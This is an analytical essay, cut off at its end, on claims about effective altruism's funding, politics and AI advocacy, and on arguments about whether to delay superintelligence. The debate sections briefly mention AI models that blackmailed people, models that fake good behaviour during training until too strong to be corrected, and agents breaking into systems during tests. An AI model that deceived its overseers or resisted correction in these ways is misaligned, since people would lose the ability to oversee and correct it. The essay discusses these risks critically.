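Global health still receives the largest share, but that share has shrunk. *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records, found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, of which about 63 per cent went to global health. The two counts use different methods, so the fall from 63 to 50 per cent is only approximate. Moore's figures show a clearer recent change, with catastrophic risks rising from about 20 per cent of the total in 2024 to 30 per cent a year later.

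Coefficient Giving accounts for that rise. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it gave over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 per cent up on the year before, and that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million to $157 million. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) puts all its AI safety grants, including those outside technical research, at about $400 million, a best guess from public information. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals together. The movement's largest funder therefore now gives about as much to AI safety as to human health, poverty and animals combined.

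The shift in money comes mostly from one very large foundation. Among all the other organisations, the shares moved the other way, with global health rising from about 60 to 70 per cent of giving and catastrophic risks falling from about 20 to 10 per cent. Exceptions include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86 per cent of the roughly $34 million the fund gave that year went to AI.

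Whether the poor lost funding is a separate question, and careful people have misjudged it. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) first reported that AI was displacing global health funding. Readers then pointed out gaps in the data, including that a public database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks that year. After adding more sources, the author withdrew some of the original observations. Total funding no longer seemed to be falling, and GiveWell's funding was holding steady, though not growing as fast as the rest.

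GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) supports the corrected version of the claim. In the twelve months to January 2026, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes, 8 per cent more than the year before, and raised $616 million, 49 per cent more. Individual donors provided 84 per cent of the money raised. GiveWell raised $189 million more than it directed, partly because it now prefers to start each year with enough money to cover its grants. A shortage of donations caused by AI therefore can't have limited its grantmaking.

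Coefficient Giving held its support for GiveWell's programmes at $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025, even as its budget grew quickly. Someone who thinks malaria nets are the best use of money could fairly call that a loss, especially in a year when cuts to foreign aid left health programmes short of money.

Funding for AI safety could overtake funding for global health in 2026, though both are growing. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion on AI safety this year and that another $350 million will come through Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warned in his March letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or pass $1 billion. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) links the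 $1 billion commitment to a decision by Coefficient Giving. The foundation spread its last big pledge to GiveWell over three years, so this money may not all arrive at once either.

Members' opinions have shifted along with the money. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 EA Survey, which about 1,850 people answered. Around 70 per cent rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty that highly. Global health dominated when the surveys began in 2015, and only AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since then.

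Respondents would on average give 35 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 37 per cent to helping people now. Highly engaged respondents would give 39 per cent to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to helping people now.

Counting only first choices makes the gap look much wider. In an earlier wave, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that 47 per cent of highly engaged respondents put only a longtermist cause first, while 13 per cent put a near-term one first. Less engaged people leaned slightly the other way. The two results are compatible because someone can think malaria matters a great deal and still rank AI above it. Critics are more likely to think the movement is all about AI if they talk to its most committed members than if they look at its donors.

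Careers are harder to count than grants. In 2016, 80,000 Hours, the movement's main source of careers advice, called AI the world's most pressing problem, and in 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AI. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. According to Berger, MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. AI careers have grown, but these examples don't show how many of these people would otherwise have worked on poverty.

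AI is now the leading cause for the movement's biggest funder and for many committed members. The claim is wrong if it means that effective altruists have abandoned the poor, who received more of the movement's money in 2025 than AI did.

### Whether poverty work was bait

Weiss-Blatt's evidence for a bait-and-switch consists largely of old forum posts, some of them embarrassing. In 2011 a high-school student noticed that an EA careers group only talked about saving lives. An influential member who posted as "utilitymonster" replied that this was the right approach. The group should talk about saving lives in public, let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and direct resources to reducing it later if a good opportunity arose.

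Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander thought people who supported AI charities, as he did, should be fairly quiet about them in public. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, and said getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage.

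Some insiders disliked this at the time. Jan Kulveit, who organised training camps, said in 2018 that the gap between the public material and what the core believed made the movement look, with some exaggeration, like a conspiracy or a church. Sam Hilton, a community organiser, felt in 2020 that his careers coach had a hidden agenda to push him into AI. Weiss-Blatt also draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that the movement has always had one message for newcomers and another for the core. Gleiberman adds that the core once regarded grants to students at elite universities as among the worst forms of charity, but ended up treating them as an excellent one.

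These quotations show that several influential people wanted to lead with poverty while caring more about AI, but not that the movement's founders agreed on a plan. Weiss-Blatt chose them from years of argument among people who disagreed, and Yudkowsky was never in charge of the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of its founders, Will MacAskill, did write in 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" poverty for anyone who took the arguments seriously. But he wrote this openly, in a comment on a public forum, where he also said that saving a life in a poor country was still good.

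A 2019 EA guide advised organisers to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel misled. Weiss-Blatt treats this as more image management, but an honest organiser who realised that newcomers could feel misled would do the same.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42 per cent of respondents had switched cause after joining. Of those, 57 per cent had left global poverty and 54 per cent had moved to long-term risks, so each group was a little under a quarter of all respondents. The figures would look similar whether members had been funnelled towards long-term risks, a good argument had persuaded them, or unconvinced people had drifted away.

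The reply that changing priorities in response to arguments isn't capture is correct but incomplete. Berger, for example, spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He says he changed his mind because he repeatedly expected AI progress to slow down and it didn't. Outsiders can check the measurements that persuaded him. But funding makes it harder to be sure that arguments caused the change in priorities. When the largest funder in a small movement pays for AI jobs, people have an incentive to find the case for AI work convincing, even if nobody tries to deceive them.

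Weiss-Blatt goes further and says that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors as well as recruits. This part of the charge is weak, because donations for mosquito nets did buy nets. GiveWell expects its 2025 grants to provide about 16 million additional nets, and expects the programmes it funded that year to save about 86,000 lives. A front organisation would be unlikely to fund charitable work on this scale.

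Some early leaders therefore used poverty to recruit people, and some recruits had good reason to feel misled about what the movement's core members believed. But the movement did real work on poverty, and most of the donors who funded that work got what they wanted.

### The network in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in the US government. Fortune (2023) recounted that more than a dozen fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three main allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow.

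The story centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* says that Horizon trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traces Horizon's first $2.9 million to Open Philanthropy. Horizon's admirers and critics largely agree on how effective it is. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

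The critics Politico described feared that talk of long-term dangers would distract Congress from immediate rules that might restrict technology companies. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the EA Forum, read the article as suggesting that fellows might be too sympathetic to the big laboratories. Accelerationists, by contrast, accuse the same network of wanting to stifle the industry.

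The two complaints are compatible if the donors want rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The donors do have a conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and critics say the regulation the two men support would favour the company. Anthropic responds that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because rules that apply to Anthropic could still hurt its smaller rivals more. But an investment alone doesn't show why Moskovitz funds safety research, since Open Philanthropy was funding the field in 2015, years before Anthropic existed.

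Weiss-Blatt's map extends beyond Washington, listing hundreds of university laboratories, charities, think tanks and blogs. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She says those donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

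That figure is a running total, not a yearly budget, and Roytburg doesn't say which years it covers. Weiss-Blatt's earlier Techdirt article, *2023*, counted half a billion dollars since 2014, so the later total probably covers a little over a decade. It is plausible, and perhaps low, if Coefficient Giving alone gave around $400 million in 2025. But Weiss-Blatt has also written about a single cryptocurrency donation of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute. If the billion includes that gift, most of it came from one donation rather than from a large number of grants.

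The total also combines different activities, since "study or reduce" covers both a lobbyist and a mathematician working on how to train safe models. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of the field, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment research alone at $336 million. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and a laboratory could use the results with or without government regulation.

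In 2026 the New York Post cited a much larger number, from a Bull Moose Project report which said that Coefficient Giving and its allies had already spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's account deceptive. Even on the report's own numbers, only $611 million, about a tenth of the total, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, so it is misleading to present the rest as the cost of AI doomerism.

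However, AI safety funding is concentrated among a few donors. The grants in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, and nearly three-quarters came from Coefficient Giving. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest, much of the field would lose their jobs. Few people would consider this healthy, and Coefficient Giving itself is trying to bring in other donors.

Weiss-Blatt credits the network with influencing President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government under Rishi Sunak, and the EU's AI Act. It probably had some influence, especially in 2023, when few officials knew much about AI and the network could offer people who did. Its most ambitious proposals did badly. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* describes a federal bill, drafted by the Center for AI Policy, that would have let one official shut down the most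 advanced AI development for six months. No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor it. Reason also objected to SB 1047, a milder Californian bill backed by the Center for AI Safety. The state legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

It is harder to judge how much effective altruists influenced export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner notes that effective altruists and national security hawks both favour them. We can't tell from the adoption of the controls which group mattered, and the hawks had plenty of influence before Horizon existed.

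By 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the White House's adviser on AI was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of the network's fiercest opponents. Both facts suggest that the donors did not control federal policy. The evidence does support the claim that a few of them built a well-funded network with unusual access to Congress and occasionally influenced policy.

### Whether donors manufactured public distrust

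Sacks made the boldest of the four claims in a post on X in November 2025. Roytburg reports that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He called Open Philanthropy's grants "propaganda money". As evidence that they had worked, he pointed to a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He had expressed the idea before, and *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a LessWrong post, had already criticized him for talking about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

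China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in each. Chinese incomes have risen very fast alongside new technology, and the Chinese government controls what the press prints about it. Other rich democracies would be a fairer comparison. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, which gives the same percentages for China and the United States, puts Canada at 40 and the Netherlands at 36. American donors probably haven't spent as heavily on making the Dutch afraid of AI.

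The public also seems to worry about different things than the donors do. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. Adelstein supports the movement, so readers might discount his claim, but Weiss-Blatt has published a similar finding. Reletter's *AI Panic* lists an issue of her newsletter about a study of which AI harms would move the public to act. According to the issue's summary, years of warnings about human extinction "failed to resonate". If she is right, those warnings can't be the reason most Americans distrust AI, which undermines Sacks's explanation.

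In April 2026 the Washington Post investigated organised campaigns that work with social media influencers to warn about AI. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* names ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation among the groups involved. Their warnings are about superintelligent machines that subjugate or destroy humanity, not about jobs. The campaigns may well change some minds, and people who see a paid video ought to know who paid for it. But the Post's report appeared five months after Sacks declared that the damage was done, and it covered what the campaigners produce without measuring how many viewers believed it.

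AI companies have also spread these warnings. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that their chief executives saw the power of the extinction story in 2023 and pushed it. The article compares them to tobacco executives and says politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. It offers no record of executives deciding to do this, so the motive is speculative, but the most widely heard warnings did come from people selling the product.

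Effective altruists like to cite those executives as proof that one can worry about AI without taking the movement's money. But they are imperfect examples, because Anthropic had early investment from the movement's donors and Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. Geoffrey Hinton is a better example. He helped invent modern AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Adelstein's reply doesn't depend on whether the people who worry are independent of the movement. He says that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it."

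Sacks's claim is the least supported of the four. The network probably helped put the word "extinction" into public debate, and it may have strengthened fears people already had. Sacks compared two countries, which doesn't show that the network created those fears. Showing that would require comparing people who saw the campaigns with similar people who didn't, or tracking opinion before and after the money arrived.

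## The argument that delaying AI costs lives

Sacks and Weiss-Blatt focus on who funds the warnings about AI. Other accelerationists argue that delaying AI lets people die. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which comes to about 62 million a year. If advanced AI would cure many of the diseases that kill them, then delaying it by a year means more people die. Effective altruists can't easily dismiss this argument, because their own work involves comparing how many deaths different choices would prevent.

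### Why Bostrom put safety above speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. That gives 10²³ people, so every century of delay forfeits about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

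Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth 1 per cent of that, or ten million years, which is far longer than any policy could delay AI. Someone who wants to maximise total human welfare should therefore accept any realistic delay that makes extinction even slightly less likely.

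The argument doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, but it does assume that people who might exist count as much as people who already do. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which we have duties only to people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create someone wrongs nobody. On that view, extinction would be terrible mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life, a harm Bostrom put in the same class as world poverty and disease. His paper, which effective altruists cite in support of caution, also contains an argument for speed. If some people alive now might survive long enough to enjoy enormously extended lives, speed would matter a great deal to them, because they would have to stay alive until the technology arrived.

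### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett, the effective altruist who co-founded the automation startup Mechanize, begins by arguing that no one can predict how AI policy will affect the far future. Experts still disagree about what a housing rule will do over the next twenty or thirty years, so he thinks it isn't credible to claim to know what an AI rule will do over billions of years. Anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future, he argues, would have to show that the delay permanently improves the course of events, rather than just postponing a transition to an AI-controlled world that was coming anyway.

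The natural reply is that extinction is a special case. Nobody can predict what people will be doing in a million years, but if an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, we could be fairly sure that there would be no people then. Barnett accepts this about asteroids. His second premise is that AI is different, because an AI that destroyed humanity would not leave the universe empty. This would still be a catastrophe for the eight billion people it replaced, but the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own and might settle the galaxy.

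Barnett reads Bostrom too narrowly. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A galaxy full of machines that feel nothing, or that use up the stars for some worthless purpose, would qualify. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to the replacement of humans by machines unless the machines' future would be roughly as good as ours.

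Barnett thinks it might be. He sees no reason why consciousness should require neurons, and he expects systems trained on human writing to share many human ideas about morality. He also thinks humans set a low moral standard for AI to meet, citing factory farming. These are reasonable guesses, but being able to feel wouldn't make a machine kind or happy. The same objection applies to e/acc's hopes for conscious machines.

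The argument also depends heavily on these guesses. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the machines' future would be worthless, a tenth of Bostrom's 10²³ lives is still at stake, which is far more than eight billion. Barnett has a better defence, which is to refuse to decide the question by astronomical numbers. Many people would sympathise, but he could do that and still give future people some weight.

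If he is right so far, the remaining stakes are the lives of people now alive, whom AI might kill or save. Barnett points out that nearly all the usual stories of doom involve an extremely capable AI, and that such an AI could also be extremely good at medicine. Yudkowsky, for instance, has described an AI that invents molecular machines more sophisticated than living cells. Such machines could presumably repair an ageing body too. This argument doesn't show whether AI will kill or save people, but it makes it awkward to be confident about the danger while dismissing the benefit.

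### What a year's delay has to buy

Barnett says the question then depends on numbers. The simplest calculation uses two, 60 million deaths a year and 8 billion people alive. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1 per cent of 8 billion people, or 80 million lives, in expectation. A year's delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by 60/80, or 0.75, of a percentage point.

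The break-even point is proportional to the share of deaths AI would prevent. It is 0.25 points if AI would prevent a third of deaths, and 0.075 points if it would prevent a tenth.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI if it lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

| | One year's delay for ten points | Ten years' delay for one point |
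|---|---|---|
| Lives lost to the delay, if AI would prevent every death | 60 million | 600 million |
| Expected lives saved by the lower risk | 800 million | 80 million |
| Life-years lost to the delay, at 10 per death | 0.6 billion | 6 billion |
| Expected life-years saved by the lower risk, at 40 per person | 32 billion | 3.2 billion |

He is right about both delays if we count lives. The first prevents more than thirteen times as many deaths as it causes. The second causes seven and a half times as many deaths as it prevents, and would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points to prevent as many as it causes. His verdict on the second holds as long as AI would prevent more than about 13 per cent of the decade's deaths.

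He overstates the toll, however. He says that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die during a ten-year delay, but ten years at 62 million deaths a year is 620 million. An ageing population would raise that somewhat, but some of those deaths are from accidents and violence, which he doesn't mention. Even if AI would cure everything at once, the delay would have to last about sixteen years at the present rate to reach a billion deaths. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because 620 million is still far more than 80 million.

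The fraction of deaths that AI would prevent is much harder to estimate. Barnett himself has explained why better research doesn't produce cures immediately. Spending more on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, which depended on other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. If every cure comes ten years after the AI, postponing the AI by a year still postpones every cure by a year, so the lag alone doesn't reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. Delay would cause fewer deaths if clinical trials, factories and clinics would have held up the cures anyway. Many people also die of diseases that we already know how to prevent, such as malaria, so discovering a cure doesn't guarantee that the deaths will be prevented.

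Counting years of life instead of lives can change whether a delay seems worthwhile, because most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young. Suppose that a person cured by AI would live another 10 years before dying of something else, and that the average person alive today has 40 years left. A one-year delay would then save as many years of life as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.19 of a percentage point. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would still lose more years of life than it saved, but less than twice as many. If each cure added only five years, that delay would save slightly more years than it lost.

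The life-year calculation assumes that AI greatly improves medicine but people still age. If AI stopped ageing, each person it saved might gain centuries, but so would everyone who survived because the risk was lower. Both sides of the comparison would grow by about the same factor, and the break-even point would return to roughly 0.75. The calculation therefore strengthens the case for caution only if AI's medical benefits are fairly modest by comparison.

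### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Barnett's last two premises are that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk. In his view, people made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics safer by using them widely, noticing what went wrong and fixing it. He thinks language models have improved in the same way and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process.

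Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that present training methods will produce AIs with alien goals. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who like ice cream. They argue that an AI's real preferences would be just as hard to foresee, and that a powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

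Barnett and his co-founders reply that evolution can select only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts all of a network's connections directly. They think this training is more like raising a child than like evolution, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

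They also examine the evidence in the book's online appendix, which includes a model that blackmailed someone and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say this behaviour is recognisably human, so it is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. Their title refers to a further complaint, that no amount of good behaviour would count against the theory because a hostile AI might be pretending. They add that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without evidence.

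The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, and because nobody has repeatedly trained this one to seem friendly. A related reply on the EA Forum argued that if we can describe how a capable model would fake good behaviour during training, it is only mildly reassuring that current models don't, because they may not be able to. Another commenter called alien preferences a red herring because a human with superhuman intelligence and selfish aims would also be dangerous, which seems right.

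Yudkowsky and Soares's most important claim is that engineers will get only one try, because nobody can correct an AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist and AIs too strong to stop. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in a similar middle range, where people can find and fix problems.

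Much of the dispute depends on how long that middle range lasts and whether faults show up in it. Engineers learned a lot from aeroplane crashes because they happened one at a time. They could also learn from an AI that failed in small, visible ways, but not from one that behaved well until it was strong enough not to. The essay predates the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Its general demand for testable predictions is still fair, and safety researchers ought to be able to say which observations would make them worry less.

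### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 and considered only people who already exist, leaving aside future generations and the moral status of machines. He thinks building superintelligence should be compared to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, not to Russian roulette.

His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, the annual chance of dying stays at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, expected life after launching is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97 per cent. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, x must be below a third for launching to increase expected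 life.

These limits result from the enormous potential benefit and from having only two options. Even Barnett, who is not especially cautious about AI, has said he probably wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point increase in extinction risk to cure ageing.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. The risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for

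E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time people live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the years that follow. The best wait is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that is negative. Roughly speaking, people should wait as long as another year of research removes more risk than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as Bostrom posted it on the LessWrong forum, gives these best waits:

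| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when research is very fast, because it soon reduces the risk enough, and often when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the initial risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace.

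One of the model's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because a constant rate at that level gives people an average of 40 years left to live. Among 8 billion people, that rate implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number, because the world's population is fairly young and most of its deaths are decades away. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and shrinks by 10 per cent a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.75 per cent in the same formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, or nearer nine after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. If the initial risk is 5 per cent, the best wait is still zero.

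The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, centuries of extra life lose most of their value, and the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Bostrom includes such discounting and says it doesn't overturn his basic result. That is true in many cases, but with an initial risk of 50 per cent and no safety progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

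In later versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that life after AI is better as well as longer, which favours an earlier launch. He also assumes that people are more averse to risking their lives, which favours a later one. He notes that an early launch suits people who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gave priority to the worst off would therefore launch AI earlier.

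He refines the argument by dividing the wait into two parts. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will behave. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their research, so he expects a burst of safety progress that slows down after a year or so. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he thinks the results should determine how long the pause lasts.

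The advice is sensible only if someone pauses. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it might lose its lead if it paused. He also lists ways a government-imposed pause could go wrong. For instance, work might move to less careful developers or to the military, chips might keep improving so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy.

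Critics mostly attacked Bostrom's starting point. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom lets a social planner decide about superintelligence without consulting the people affected. Existing people, he argued, want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a calculation of healthy life-years leaves much of that out. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics and was exploring the implications of one part of a more complicated view. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

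Two other objections are that the surgery comparison omits some possible outcomes. Some people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death and would make the gamble less attractive. Doctors might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case people could wait much longer before developing it. Bostrom accepts this and models the effect of lower death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. On the website version of the paper, he calls it "clear" that we can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. On LessWrong he calls it "plausible", which better describes what his models show.

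### Money and medicine in Jones's model

Barnett promises greater prosperity as well as better medicine, but the two don't justify the same amount of risk. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2023), examines the choice between economic growth and survival. According to notes on a talk he gave at Markus Academy (2023), an imaginary planner decides how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the welfare people get from consumption.

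The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same welfare however rich they are, and when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

For example, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and that people would initially give up six years' consumption for an extra year of life. The planner should continue until an extra year of life is worth ten years' consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. With risk aversion of 1, this takes 40 years and makes people about 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total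 risk of just over 4 per cent. Economists disagree about the level of risk aversion, and a small change in it turns a reckless policy into a fairly cautious one.

The calculation began as a rough estimate, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the result surprised Jones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports the result with a different model, in which the risk increases as the economy grows. In this model, a planner whose risk aversion is above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth, while a planner whose risk aversion is 1 or below tolerates much more.

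Jones's planner will accept far more risk if AI also makes people live longer. Additional goods add less and less to people's lives, but extra years are what extinction would take away. If AI halved the death rate, it would double life expectancy, and a person who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death to get it. Barnett's case for running a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on more and better products.

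The basic model assumes a constant annual risk, so it leaves out any benefit from waiting. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added safety progress and growth from sources other than AI. In August 2025 Houlden found that his code had sometimes failed to find the best answer, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), Jones also considered spending more on safety, which might reduce the risk without delaying the benefits.

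### Growing out of danger

Bostrom and Jones ask how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this trade-off usually does not exist. If they are right, even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster progress.

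*AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes two reasons why faster progress could reduce risk. Faster progress shortens the time we spend at dangerous stages, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. On this view, risk rises as dangerous technologies appear and falls once people are rich enough to prefer security to more growth.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 per cent annual risk of extinction until its technology advances enough to make it safe. If that takes twenty years, the total risk is about 4 per cent, but if it takes five, the total is about 1 per cent. If hurrying tripled the annual risk, the total over five years would still be about 3 per cent. Faster progress can therefore reduce the total risk even if it makes each year more dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as the counter-intuitive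 result of an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020.

But the result changes if the danger comes from taking each step. With a risk of 0.4 per cent per step, the total is about 4 per cent at any speed. If haste doubles the risk of each step, because researchers have less time to test what they build, the total rises to about 8 per cent. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) includes both kinds of danger. In the model, waiting exposes humanity to nuclear war and other existing threats, while launching superintelligence carries its own risk, which safety work can reduce. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

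Fears about AI mostly concern the second kind of danger, so Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument applies better to technology in general than to the launch of superintelligence. It also holds only if people spend their new wealth on safety and have time to do so before the worst danger arrives. Aschenbrenner himself has warned that international competition could make racing through an intelligence explosion extremely dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* draws a more cautious lesson from similar growth models. If societies care more about safety as they get richer, perhaps they should already put safety ahead of faster growth.

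### Future people and second chances

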